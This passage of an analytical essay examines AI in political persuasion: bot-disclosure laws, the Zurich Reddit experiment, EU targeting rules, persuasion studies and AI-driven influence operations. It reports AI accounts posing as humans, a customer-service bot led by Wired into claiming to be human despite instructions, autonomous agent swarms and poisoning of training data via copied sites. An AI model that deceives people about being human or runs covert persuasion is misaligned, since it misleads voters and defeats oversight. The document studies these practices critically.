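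Other experiments have found a larger penalty. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, cites one study in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI instead of a human as the author, and another in which people disliked vaccine messages labelled as coming from an AI. The results may differ largely because the researchers measured different things. A person can rate an argument poorly because a machine wrote it and still move towards its conclusion, and Gallegos and colleagues measured that movement. In Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments, warning people that the AI would try to change their minds likewise had no clear effect.

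There are good reasons not to treat the null result as final. Participants read about unfamiliar policies in July 2024, and the label described the AI as an expert, which few campaigns would have to do. The messages were also dry and factual. An argument from evidence loses little when readers learn that a machine wrote it, since they can assess the evidence either way. A story about caring for a sick father would lose much more, because the machine never had that experience. Gallegos and colleagues expect labels to matter more if AI messages become more personal.

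### The Zurich bots on Reddit

In a notorious test of undisclosed AI, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that an AI had written them. Some posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement.

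The forum's members give a mark called a delta to comments that change their minds. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human ones. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. After an outcry and threats of legal action from Reddit, the researchers decided not to publish.

The experiment couldn't show how much an AI gains by passing as human, although the result is often taken as proof of this. It compared undisclosed AI comments with ordinary human ones, and no group saw the same AI comments with a label. The AI may have been more persuasive simply because it wrote longer and better-informed replies than people commenting quickly. On the evidence from Gallegos and colleagues, its factual arguments would probably have worked about as well with a label, while its invented life stories would not.

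Concealment gave the researchers access to the forum's members, who had come to argue with other people. The forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI. If the accounts had identified themselves, moderators could have removed them and members could have ignored them. A label may affect who agrees to read a message even if it doesn't change the message's effect on those who do. The label experiments don't measure this because they show the message to every participant.

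Like covert steering, undisclosed automation takes away a person's consent whether or not it changes their mind. If a duty to disclose automation rests on consent, it has to require notice before the conversation starts, while the person can still decline.

Neither version of California's law clearly covers what happened. SB 1001 doesn't apply, because the bots sold nothing and sought no votes. Wilson's bill dropped those conditions, but her amended version covered only bots that communicate autonomously, and the Zurich researchers said they had reviewed each comment before posting it.

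### Who can avoid the duty

Thousands of people who enjoy picking arguments apart failed to expose the Zurich accounts over four months. Readers in general are poor at recognizing AI writing. In Gallegos and colleagues' study, 39% of participants who saw no label thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest weren't sure.

Platforms have more information than readers do, but they miss bots too. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a study in which researchers used models like the one behind ChatGPT to create accounts that platforms neither detected nor removed. Outside estimates of the share of bots on Twitter in 2022 ran from 25% to 68%, too wide a range for a regulator to tell whether a disclosure law was working.

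A chatbot's own answer about whether it is an AI is not reliable either. The committee describes a test in which *Wired* easily got a customer-service bot from Bland AI to claim that it was human, even though the bot had instructions to disclose that it was an AI.

Investigators caught Kramer by tracing his calls, so they didn't have to recognise a machine by ear. A telephone industry group that traces illegal calls back through the companies that carried them identified Lingo. Lingo named the company that had sent it the calls, and that company named the contractor whose client was Kramer. Investigators then obtained his emails by subpoena, including his instructions on which number to display. No comparable system traces a social media post to the person whose software wrote it. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can switch off the watermarking that was supposed to help.

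The disclosure duty therefore binds identifiable actors with something to lose. An inspector can check a political party's public chatbot in a few minutes by looking for a notice and asking the chatbot whether it is human, without making any political judgment. A registered campaign or a large AI company will usually comply because it loses little by labeling its chatbot. Foreign governments won't comply, and neither will the operators of bot farms, whose fake accounts depend on passing for citizens. Most of these rules don't cover people who paste AI text into their own accounts, because a person did the posting.

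Uneven compliance could even make matters worse. Voters who get used to seeing labels on compliant bots may assume that an unlabeled bot is a person. No study seems to have measured this effect for chatbots.

### The federal push against state AI laws

In the United States, nearly all the rules that require disclosing a written chatbot come from the states, and the Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 House Republicans passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a tax bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 to 1. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* reports that the Justice Department then set up an AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in court. In March the White House released a legislative framework that recommended against creating any new federal body to regulate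 AI.

The Regulatory Review counts bot-disclosure laws among the task force's targets and calls them the only domestic legal check on automated political accounts. That overstates SB 1001's effect, given its record. The task force can suspend a state law only by persuading a judge that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, and Congress has passed no general statute on chatbots that a state law could conflict with. SB 1001 would also be an awkward target because it covers every automated account and doesn't mention AI.

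The threat of a federal lawsuit probably matters more for laws that states haven't passed yet. A legislature that has watched a broad bill like Wilson's fail may hesitate to try again if it also expects to be sued. The telephone rule is safer because Congress wrote the consent requirement into the statute and people who receive illegal calls can sue without waiting for any agency to act.

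## Individual targeting: whose data shaped the message

A voter who knows she is talking to a machine may still not know what data its operator has about her. Microtargeting uses such data to choose or shape messages for small groups or individuals, and it can mislead without a false statement. In Germany's 2021 federal election, the liberal party FDP showed Facebook users with "green" interests an ad promising more climate protection through a state limit on CO2. Dark Reading's *Bundestag Bungle* reports that frequent travellers got a different FDP ad, which rejected state measures, bans and restrictions on freedom as answers to challenges like climate change. Each ad might pass a fact-check, but a voter who saw only one couldn't notice the conflict.

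### The conditions in Article 18

Article 18 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the TTPA, sets strict conditions for using personal data to decide who sees an online political ad or to spread the ad further.

The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must have collected that data from the person herself. This rules out files bought from a data broker, like the one in the second version of the Wisconsin case. A party that copies a voter's public posts still needs her consent to use them to target her.

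She must give that consent explicitly and separately for political advertising, so agreeing to a website's general terms isn't enough. If her browser has already signalled a refusal, the site may not ask again unless circumstances have changed substantially. If she refuses, she must be able to use an equivalent version of the service without political ads.

A controller may not profile people using sensitive data, even with their consent. Profiling is automated processing that evaluates something about a person. Sensitive data includes political opinions, religion, ethnic origin and health. The regulation's recitals, which guide its interpretation, extend the ban to inferences from innocuous data. A party that infers from a man's shopping that he is probably conservative has profiled his political opinions, even if it guessed wrong or gave the category a neutral name.

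Nobody may target a person known "with reasonable certainty" to be at least a year below voting age. Where people vote at 18, the protection ends on the seventeenth birthday. Controllers don't have to collect extra data to check anyone's age, which protects privacy but leaves many children unidentified.

Parties can still send newsletters to members and subscribers, as long as they don't use personal data to select among them or vary what they receive. Anyone who does target an ad must tell recipients which groups it was aimed at, what kinds of data they used and whether an AI system did the targeting.

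The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, is writing guidelines on these rules. In a discussion paper, the EDPB (2026) asked companies and campaigners how they separate permissible personalisation from prohibited profiling. According to the EDPB's *Report on stakeholder event on processing of personal data* (2026), they had few established practices to offer and disagreed on whether a publisher may use an IP address to show an ad only in one town. Several said the easiest way to comply was to stop using personal data or stop selling political ads.

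### The older rules beneath it

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts the use of data about political opinions but allows exceptions, including one for explicit consent. The TTPA removes these exceptions for profiling in online political ads. A voter can still consent to a polling company analysing her political opinions, but not to a party using them to target online ads at her.

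The DSA covers all ads on online platforms. As Bressanelli and Bernardi note, it bans platforms from showing ads based on profiling with sensitive data. It also bans them from showing profiled ads to users they know with reasonable certainty are minors. The ban on profiled ads to minors fills a gap in the TTPA in countries like Austria, where people vote at 16. Article 18 of the TTPA allows a party there to target a consenting 16-year-old, but the DSA bars the platform from showing her an ad based on her profile.

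The DSA's ban on targeting ads by profiling people with sensitive data has changed at least one product. In June 2024, LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers target EU users by their LinkedIn group membership, which can reveal political opinions. It did so after civil-society groups complained and the European Commission asked it for information. The Commission imposed no penalty.

The United States has no equivalent of Article 18. Campaigns can get voter rolls from the states, add details from commercial brokers and tailor messages to each voter. No general federal law requires the voter's consent. California's main privacy law covers for-profit businesses, which leaves out most campaigns, but a newer law lets residents ask all registered data brokers to delete their data with a single request. In 2020, Representative Anna Eshoo introduced a bill to ban microtargeted political ads, but it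 never passed.

The Federal Trade Commission can act when someone lies about collecting data. In 2019 it found that Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that profiled voters, had deceived Facebook users about what its app gathered. The rule it applied prohibited deception, so an honest request for the same data would not have broken it. Any broader limit would also have to be consistent with *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court treated a restriction on using data for marketing as a restriction on speech.

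### Reprimands and one large fine

No authority appears to have announced a decision under Article 18 yet. The European cases so far have applied older data-protection law, and one of them was against the European Commission, which had proposed the TTPA.

In September 2023 the European Commission advertised on X to build Dutch support for its "chat control" proposal, which critics feared would let authorities read private messages. PPC Land's *European data watchdog finds EU Commission illegally targeted political ads on X* reports that the campaign ran for two weeks and excluded people who had interacted with certain keywords. According to noyb, the Vienna privacy group that brought the complaint, the keywords included "brexit", "Marine Le Pen", "Giorgia Meloni" and "Christian". Together they filtered out people likely to be on the right, though none of these words is itself a political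 opinion.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, ruled in December 2024 that the Commission had used sensitive data without a legal basis. It found the Commission responsible even though X held the data and ran the ads. It issued a reprimand, which is a formal finding of a breach, and considered a fine unnecessary because the Commission had stopped the practice. Agence Europe's *European Commission's targeted advertising campaign* reported that noyb had also complained about X to the Dutch data protection authority, but no outcome seems to be public.

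In 2021 the German satirical television show *ZDF Magazin Royale* asked viewers to install a browser extension that recorded how parties targeted them on Facebook. The privacy group noyb used the recordings to file complaints against six parties in March 2023. In decisions dated 24 September 2026, Berlin's data-protection authority found that the CDU, the SPD, the Greens and the Left had broken the GDPR. *Politisches Microtargeting von vier Parteien war rechtswidrig* (Rochel, 2026) reports a spokesman for the authority as saying that the parties had targeted people by their presumed political opinions without explicit consent, and that the decisions were not yet final.

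The authority reprimanded the four parties but did not fine them or ban further targeting. Its reasoning is hard to assess because noyb published only the first page of each letter (Rijo, 2026, *Berlin finds CDU, SPD, Greens and Left broke GDPR with Facebook targeting*). A fifth case, against the far-right AfD, is still open. In March 2026, a Berlin court ordered the party to give the authority the information it had requested, and the party appealed. No decision on the sixth party, the small Ecological Democratic Party, seems to be public.

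noyb (2026) complained that another federal election had taken place before the authority decided. A party that gains votes by unlawful targeting and receives a reprimand five years later has lost very little. The cases also depended on a television audience willing to record its own ads, since Facebook kept the targeting criteria secret. The TTPA's duty to disclose those criteria should make the next complaint easier to prove, at least against advertisers who comply with it.

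Austria imposed the only large fine. Austrian Post had used customers' ages and addresses to calculate which party each was likely to support, and sold the results, according to Post & Parcel's *Austrian Post fined €18 million for selling customer data*. It had scored about 2.2 million people. Austria's highest administrative court upheld the main findings in 2026 but cut the fine to €13 million. The fine also covered the misuse of data on how often people received parcels. The case lasted nearly seven years, and a lower court once threw out the fine, according to GRC Report's *Austrian High Court Upholds €13 Million GDPR Fine Over Political Profiling*.

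The court held that a statistical guess about someone's politics is sensitive data. This is the most useful part of the judgment for AI, because a language model can make such a guess from a few paragraphs of ordinary writing. The company had believed that its scores weren't personal data. According to the official summary published by JUSLINE (2026), the court still found gross negligence but counted this mistake in the company's favour when it set the fine.

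Private lawsuits have produced orders stronger than the reprimands. In December 2025 Austria's Supreme Court ruled that Meta's personalised advertising was unlawful, partly because Meta had processed information revealing political views. Marchandon reported for Reuters that Meta must give users full access to their data, including its sources and recipients, within 14 days of a request.

Data-protection authorities can now fine breaches of Article 18 up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That percentage is lower than the 6% for breaches of the sponsorship rules, but €20 million would be a far heavier penalty for most parties. An EU institution that repeated the Commission's campaign would risk a fine of at most €50,000 per infringement.

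### How much persuasion targeting adds

The best-known evidence that an AI persuades better when it has personal data comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), by Francesco Salvi and colleagues. They had 900 Americans debate assigned positions online against another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

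Salvi and colleagues compared GPT-4, given personal data about the participant it was debating, with a human opponent who had no such data. GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human 64% of the time, excluding ties. The odds that a participant would move towards the opponent's position were 81% higher with GPT-4 than with the human (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). Without the data, GPT-4 was not reliably more persuasive than a human. Human debaters gained no detectable advantage from having the data.

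The headline comparison both replaces a human with GPT-4 and gives GPT-4 personal data. For a law on targeting, only the effect of the data matters. The right measure is therefore the difference between GPT-4 with and without the data, but 900 people divided among twelve experimental conditions are enough to estimate it only roughly.

Larger studies that isolated the effect of personal data found that it was small. In 2024 Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had GPT-4 write political messages for 8,587 people, tailoring some messages on the spot to the reader's demographic and political details. The tailored messages moved opinion by 4.8 points and the others by 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. In the later UK experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, personal data added 0.4 points.

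Ben Tappin and colleagues got a better result in 2023 with a different method. They tested a set of policy ads on the public, then used machine learning to predict which ad would work best on which kind of person. When all the ads were about the same policy, targeting them this way was on average at least 70% more persuasive than the alternatives, including showing everyone the single best ad. The advantage appeared mainly on one of the two issues they studied. Targeting by several traits did no better than targeting by one, so a campaign that knows someone's party may gain little from also knowing their age, religion and income.

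Studies that match messages to personality report some of the largest effects. In 2017 Sandra Matz and colleagues showed Facebook ads to more than 3.5 million people and found that ads matched to a person's extraversion or openness to new experience got up to 40% more clicks and 50% more purchases. Dean Eckles and colleagues objected that Facebook's system chooses which users see each ad, so the groups may have differed before seeing the ads. In 2024 Matz and colleagues avoided that problem by running survey experiments on 1,788 people, and again found that matched messages, this time written by ChatGPT, were more influential. Almog Simchon and colleagues found that readers rated political ads slightly more persuasive when the ads matched their openness.

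These results conflict less than they seem to. A click on a cosmetics ad or a high rating for an argument is easier to get than a changed opinion on immigration. Some personality studies also compare a matched message with a deliberately mismatched one, which exaggerates the gain for a campaign, whose real alternative is a good general message. Measuring which ads worked on whom, as Tappin and colleagues did, also seems to work better than having GPT-4 guess from a profile, as Hackenburg and Margetts did.

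Personal data collected beforehand may add little to a conversation, because the listener supplies better information as she talks. A voter who writes that she is worried about her father has told the chatbot something more useful than her age and postcode. The experiments that withheld personal data still let participants talk, so the "untargeted" chatbots could also adapt to them.

The experiments also don't test the use of data to decide whom to contact, which may be its most valuable use. Researchers choose the participants and then vary the message. A campaign can use data to find undecided voters in a close district, or supporters who may not turn out, and send all of them the same text. Article 18 also restricts this use of data, so small effects from tailoring don't show that the rule is pointless.

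### A chatbot that adapts as it talks

A European party could put a chatbot on its website, open to anyone, without buying data or choosing an audience. If a visitor mentioned her job, her faith and her father's illness, the chatbot could use all three to pick its arguments. Nobody appears to have ruled on whether Article 18 would apply.

The chatbot's messages are almost certainly political advertising, since they come from a party and the TTPA covers in-house work. It is harder to show that the party used targeting techniques, which the TTPA defines as techniques that "address a political advertisement only to a specific person or group" on the basis of personal data. The party could argue that the visitor selected herself, since she would have got a reply whatever she said and her data affected only its wording.

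A broader reading treats each differently argued reply as a separate advertisement. If the party had printed ten leaflets and used data to decide which one she got, that would plainly be targeting, and a chatbot that writes an eleventh leaflet for her does much the same. The exemption for newsletters supports this reading, because a party loses it if it uses personal data to select "the recipients and the messages they receive". Lawmakers evidently had the choice of message in mind as well as the audience. The broader reading seems better, though a court could reasonably prefer the narrower one.

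If Article 18 applies, the chatbot meets the first condition because the visitor supplied the data herself. Typing a message isn't explicit consent to political targeting, so the party would need to ask before the chatbot adapts to her. The ban on sensitive profiling is the main obstacle, because people who discuss politics reveal their political opinions, and the chatbot could not profile them on that basis even with their consent.

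Applied strictly, this rule could stop a party's chatbot from tailoring its replies to a voter, as canvassers do on doorsteps. One way to limit the rule would be to distinguish answering a visitor's questions from evaluating her. A chatbot can explain care-home policy to a visitor who asks about care homes without assessing her. It is profiling her if it infers from her messages that she is anxious and religious, then picks the argument most likely to persuade such a person. Exploiting a vulnerability due to age or disability could also fall under the AI Act's ban.

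That distinction is reasonable in principle but hard to enforce. An advertiser's audience settings leave a record that an inspector can read. But a language model may infer that someone is anxious without leaving any record outside its internal calculations. An inspector could still examine the operator's instructions, any memory the system keeps about users, and any reward model used to pick replies by their predicted effect. Participants at the EDPB's event said political targeting increasingly relies on personality traits inferred from how people write.

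The rule is less likely to cover general-purpose assistants. When someone asks ChatGPT about an election, the answer counts as political advertising only if it is designed to influence the vote, which an ordinary answer isn't. An assistant that stores months of conversations may hold more information about a user than any political party does, and Article 18 wouldn't restrict the use of that information in an honest attempt to inform her. The GDPR would still apply, but her explicit consent could make it lawful to use her political opinions.

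If the operator secretly told the assistant to favour a candidate, the rule on targeting might also apply, but an authority would first have to prove that the operator gave that instruction.

### Is consent a real safeguard?

*Regulating Political Advertising in the EU* argues that explicit consent is too weak a protection, because people can't foresee how companies will combine and reuse their data. It compares this with medicine, where a patient's consent counts only if she understands the treatment's risks. It also points out that election interference harms the public, including people who never saw the ad. The FDP's two climate ads illustrate this second objection, because even if every recipient had consented to targeting, other voters would have had no chance to compare the promises.

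The first objection is weaker against Article 18 than against an ordinary cookie banner. Article 18 forbids buying data from brokers and profiling people on sensitive data even with their consent, and a person who ignores the request stays untargeted. Consent has also proved hard to obtain. Contributors to the EDPB's event said that building a separate consent system was too expensive for small publishers, and they doubted that existing systems could collect valid consent at all. In practice, the requirement has worked more like a partial ban than a formality that users click through.

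The objection about public harm is stronger, because no individual's consent can answer it. A public archive that shows every version of an ad would address it better than consent does, but the European repository was still missing in May 2026, and no archive of ads would contain what a chatbot wrote to one person in private.

Parties can also avoid the consent rule by posting for free. The TTPA doesn't cover unpaid content that users upload to a platform, even when the platform's algorithm uses personal data to decide who sees it. Before Romania's 2024 presidential election, Călin Georgescu built much of his support on TikTok in this way. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the election, finding that he had benefited unfairly from aggressive promotion through platforms' algorithms.

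## Scale and coordination: how many messages and how many fake speakers

Critics of Georgescu's TikTok campaign objected to its scale, but people use that word for three things. Reach is the number of people who see a message. Volume is the number of messages one operator sends. False multiplicity is one operator posing as many people.

Using many fake speakers is misleading in itself, while sending many messages is not. Millions of people can watch the same televised debate without forming a false belief about who is speaking. The Wisconsin chatbot held over 10,000 conversations, but each voter read only her own, so the total did not mislead her. Fake speakers would mislead her about how many people share a view. If two hundred neighbours complain separately about rising electricity bills, she has good evidence that bills are rising. She has almost none if one operator wrote all two hundred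 complaints, even if bills really are rising.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, explain why fake crowds are persuasive. People adjust their opinions more to what their peers seem to think than to evidence, and a crowd's judgment is reliable only if its members judge independently. The members of a fake crowd appear to have reached the same view independently.

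The reasons for limiting reach and volume are harm and fairness. A flaw in a service that reaches a large share of a population affects many people at once. A high volume of messages can bury other people's posts, and it can be cruel when one person receives them all. A journalist who gets ten thousand hostile messages may leave public life even if every message is accurate and signed. But limits on reach and volume also restrict honest people who are popular or prolific, so these limits need a stronger justification than a rule against fake speakers does.

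AI has made it almost free to produce messages in large numbers, and it has made one source posing as many people more convincing by giving each fake speaker a distinct voice. It has done less to increase how many people see the messages, which still depends on platforms' algorithms and on real people sharing them.

### Three documented operations

In July 2024 the US government disrupted a Russian network of fake accounts on X. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners*, an editor at the state news network RT had organised the development of software to create fictitious people and run accounts in their names. With the Kremlin's approval and money, an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, then set up an organisation whose members used the software to spread government messages.

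A fake account in the name of "Ricardo Abbott" of Minneapolis posted a video of Vladimir Putin claiming that parts of Poland, Ukraine and Lithuania had been gifts from Russian forces. The footage would have passed a test of authenticity, because Putin had said this. The deception was the pretense that a real American had chosen to share it.

The department searched 968 accounts and seized two internet domains that the operators had used to create the accounts' email addresses. It argued that the FSB's use of American domains broke sanctions law and that the payments for the domains broke money-laundering law. Neither argument concerns fake speakers, so an American company that ran the same accounts with its own money would probably have broken neither law. X suspended the remaining accounts for violating its terms of service.

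The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* describes a more ambitious approach, revealed by a leak in 2025. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University examined 399 pages that appeared to come from GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded by the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The pages describe AI personas that draw on psychological profiles of their targets and adapt during a conversation. The pages also include dossiers on 2,000 American public figures, among them at least 117 Republican members of Congress.

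Goldstein and Benson wrote in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) that GoLaxy was already carrying out such operations. The evidence is strongest for Hong Kong and Taiwan, and The Record says only that the personas were "possibly" at work in the United States. The company denied everything, but after reporters contacted it, it deleted pages from its website, including a section on its government relationships. Defense One (2025) noted that nobody had publicly confirmed direct government control. The Regulatory Review wrote that the system had "targeted" 117 members of Congress, but the dossiers show only that someone collected data on these politicians, not that a fake person wrote to any of them.

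OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that the company banned. One group, apparently run by employees of a private firm working for provincial governments, posed as Americans and wrote short comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills, which they posted on X with links to real news stories. The other group asked ChatGPT for bulk comments criticising American tariffs, and specified the number, a maximum length and a colloquial tone.

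Most of the posts got little or no visible response. OpenAI put the tariffs operation in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which grades influence campaigns by how far they spread, and found no meaningful spread of the data-centre campaign either. The second finding is fairly credible, because OpenAI has a commercial interest in data centres and might be tempted to exaggerate foreign opposition to them. However, the company mostly sees operators who use its own models, and it notes that other Chinese operations favour open models running on their own computers.

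### Swarms, and what anyone has measured

Schroeder and colleagues expect the next step to be a "swarm", a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories and pursue shared goals while varying what they write. The agents adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. The operations OpenAI found were much less autonomous, because people still ordered comments in batches. GoLaxy's documents describe a system much closer to a swarm, though the system itself may not match the description.

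The best measurement of a large campaign's effect predates generative AI. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company that employed people to run fake accounts, tried to influence American voters on Twitter. Schroeder and colleagues cite a study that detected no effect on opinions or turnout and found that 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content. They think AI could remove some of the limits that operation faced, such as the cost of staff and the slow pace of trial and error.

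Their other claims about swarms are mostly forecasts. They expect that one operator could manage thousands of personas, run millions of small experiments to find the most effective wording, and keep fake members inside a community long enough to change its norms. No study seems to have measured a swarm's effect on an election. The Zurich experiment on Reddit tested AI arguments on real users, but it did not test whether many fake speakers persuade better than one.

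*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, predicts that hybrid operations will come first, with AI supplying the quantity and people supplying local knowledge, credibility and strategy. This seems the safer forecast, since hybrids need only tools that operators already have.

Influence operations have had poor results so far, so regulators should be suspicious of estimates of influence based on the number of accounts. But these results come from operations that investigators caught, and competent operators are harder to catch.

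The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. Schroeder and colleagues infer that the copies are meant for the programs that collect training data for AI models rather than for human readers. If this works, a chatbot could repeat a claim because the claim seemed to come from hundreds of independent sources.

### Rules against fake crowds

Platforms were the first to act against one actor posing as many speakers. Their bans on coordinated inauthentic behaviour are part of their terms of service, so they can enforce them without going to court. They usually look for accounts that behave too much alike to be independent, such as accounts that post the same text within the same minute.

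AI weakens this method because it can vary the wording, tone and timing of every post. Operators also study how platforms detect them. The staff behind the data-centre campaign used ChatGPT to edit work reports, one of which recommended keeping backup accounts and separating their activity so that Facebook wouldn't detect the coordination. Genuine movements often post in sudden bursts, which makes them look coordinated, so a platform that makes its detector more sensitive to catch better fakes will also remove more real protesters.

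Platforms also have mixed motives, because fake accounts raise the activity figures on which advertising revenue depends, as Schroeder and colleagues point out. No US federal law requires platforms to look for these accounts, and in October 2025 members of Congress had to write to the companies to ask how common bots were. State bot-disclosure laws don't fill this gap, since they concern whether a speaker is a machine, not how many people are speaking.

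American law is stricter when fake speakers are used for commercial purposes. A Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in October 2024 bans reviews attributed to people who don't exist, including customers invented by AI. It also bans buying or selling fake followers, likes, views and comments. To enforce this second ban, the commission must show that the buyer or seller knew or should have known they were fake, and that they could be used to misrepresent someone's influence for a commercial purpose. Courts can impose penalties of more than $50,000 for each knowing violation.

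Regulators can enforce a rule against invented customers without testing the product. Praise for a toaster from a thousand invented customers breaks the rule even if the toaster is good. The rule has no minimum number of fake speakers, because a single invented customer already misleads.

The rule's main limit is that it applies only to commercial purposes. A candidate who buys followers to look popular with voters probably isn't covered. A vendor that serves both shops and candidates could be, because the ban on selling depends on what buyers can do with the fake followers. Targeting vendors makes sense because one company may supply fake followers to many buyers. In 2019, before the rule existed, the commission reached a $2.5 million settlement with the owner of Devumi, which had sold fake followers and likes, but suspended most of the sum.

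### The DSA's duty on the largest platforms

The DSA uses reach to decide who has duties. A platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, must assess each year what "systemic risks" its service creates, including risks to elections. The assessment must consider how fake accounts and automation could exploit the service. The platform must then take reasonable and effective measures to reduce those risks, and the European Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover if it doesn't.

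To prove a breach, the Commission has to show that the assessment or the measures were inadequate. It doesn't have to show that any post was false, who ran the fake accounts or whether they changed a vote. But it is hard to judge whether measures are "reasonable", and even good data may not settle the question. If a platform removes thousands of fake accounts, for example, the number could be evidence of its diligence or of how easily the accounts got in.

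The main test came in Romania, where Georgescu, an independent far-right candidate, won the first round of the presidential election on 24 November 2024. His campaign supposedly had no funding, but investigators alleged that he had received undeclared TikTok endorsements worth over €1 million, according to OCCRP's *EU to Investigate TikTok Over Romania’s Cancelled Presidential Elections*. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Romanian intelligence described a "highly organized" campaign by accounts that posted identical messages.

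On 6 December the Constitutional Court unanimously annulled the round. *TikTok and the Romanian elections* (Albert, 2024) explains that the court relied partly on intelligence findings about Russian influence operations. Annulment is an extreme remedy because it also cancels the votes of people who never saw a fake account. There seems to be no public estimate of how many votes the campaign changed.

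TikTok later disclosed a network of 27,217 accounts, run through a company that sells fake engagement. The accounts posted large numbers of comments promoting Georgescu and the nationalist party AUR. Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026) dates this activity to December 2024, after Georgescu had won the first round, so the figure doesn't show how much fake support he had before that vote. Paid endorsements, real enthusiasm and TikTok's own algorithm may all have contributed more to his win than fake accounts did.

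The European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok on 17 December 2024 (*Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks*, 2024). It is investigating whether TikTok did enough to stop coordinated fake accounts and automation from exploiting its recommender system. It is also examining how TikTok handled paid political content and whether it prepared for the language and circumstances of each national election.

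Nearly two years later, the Commission has not reached a decision. In January 2026 it said it was still collecting facts, which two Romanian members of the European Parliament called "unacceptably slow". In September Nathalie Loiseau, who chairs the Parliament's special committee on protecting democracy, urged the Commission to publish its results, according to Digi24's *Bruxelles-ul, îndemnat să publice ancheta privind anularea alegerilor* (2026). In October a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission was still asking TikTok for a large amount of evidence. DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026) reports that he said the start was slow because officials first had to analyse classified documents from Bucharest.

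The DSA sets no deadline for finishing such a case. The Commission has been slow with other complaints about TikTok. It opened a case in February 2024 but took two years to issue preliminary findings on addictive design, and it issued those on the "For You" feed only in November 2026. EUalive's *EU accuses TikTok of pushing users into harmful ‘rabbit holes’* notes that the Commission had not yet fined TikTok under the DSA, although it had fined X €120 million. The Romanian case may also be harder to prove, because evidence of fake coordination is in login records and payment trails, whereas anyone can see endless scrolling by opening the app.

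The proceedings have had some effect without a ruling. TikTok took steps to detect and label political accounts better, and announced a team of 120 experts for Romania's elections. It also says it removed six covert networks in 2024 that were aimed at Romanians. Voters can't check how much difference any of this made. Independent researchers might be able to, but in October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that TikTok and Meta were breaking their duty to give researchers data.

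### Making fake crowds more expensive

If regulators can't reliably find fake speakers, they could make them harder to create or slower to use. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute calls this friction. It argues that newspapers and broadcasts moved slowly enough for people to weigh what they read or heard, and that large audiences could catch a lie together. Labels alone can't restore those conditions on a platform whose design rewards speed, so the essay recommends adding back some delay and effort.

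The simplest form of friction is a limit on how often an account can post. The limit requires no judgment about content or identity, but it barely constrains an operator with many accounts.

A charge for each account more directly targets a single actor posing as many people. Schroeder and colleagues suggest "symbolic" subscription fees. If TikTok had charged €1 a month for every account in the EU, the network of 27,217 accounts would have paid about €27,000 a month, a small sum compared with the €1 million in alleged endorsements. TikTok had 135.9 million monthly users in the EU when the Commission designated it as a very large platform in 2023, according to EUbusiness, so the public would have paid around 5,000 times as much as the network. The payment records might be more useful than the fees, because they could reveal that one buyer was behind thousands of accounts, but they could also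 reveal a dissident's name.

Proof of personhood tries to avoid that trade-off. An issuer checks once that someone is a real person who hasn't registered before, then gives her a cryptographic credential. She can use it to prove to a platform that she is a unique human without revealing her name. An operator who wanted 27,217 accounts would then need credentials from 27,217 people.

Requiring verified credentials would seriously hinder anyone running many fake accounts, but people could still rent out their credentials, and hackers could take over verified accounts. Schroeder and colleagues suggest rechecking users periodically, but concede that millions of people online have no identity documents and that biometric checks threaten privacy. A whistleblower would also have to trust that the issuer and the platform will never combine their records, even if a future government demands it. The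 Regulatory Review adds that the First Amendment broadly protects anonymous political speech in the United States.

Friction also hurts small campaigns more. A tenants' group with no budget may depend on forty members posting the same appeal on the same evening, which a posting limit or coordination detector would catch. A rich party can hire influencers instead. The fairest version would let everyone post and require proof of personhood only before the platform counts an account's likes, comments and shares when ranking posts. People who lack documents or fear verification would still have less influence over what others see.

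### Choosing a number

A platform would normally set a posting limit that few honest users reach. In this example, a platform has 10 million users, and an operator wants to post 30,000 political comments a day. The figures for honest users in this table are invented.

| Daily limit per account | Honest users who would exceed it | Accounts the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 comments | 10,000 | 300 |
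| 20 comments | 100,000 | 1,500 |
| 1 comment | 3,000,000 | 30,000 |

A network the size of the Romanian one could easily reach its target under a limit of 100 or 20 comments a day. Only a limit of one a day would keep it below 30,000, and that would restrict almost a third of the platform's honest users.

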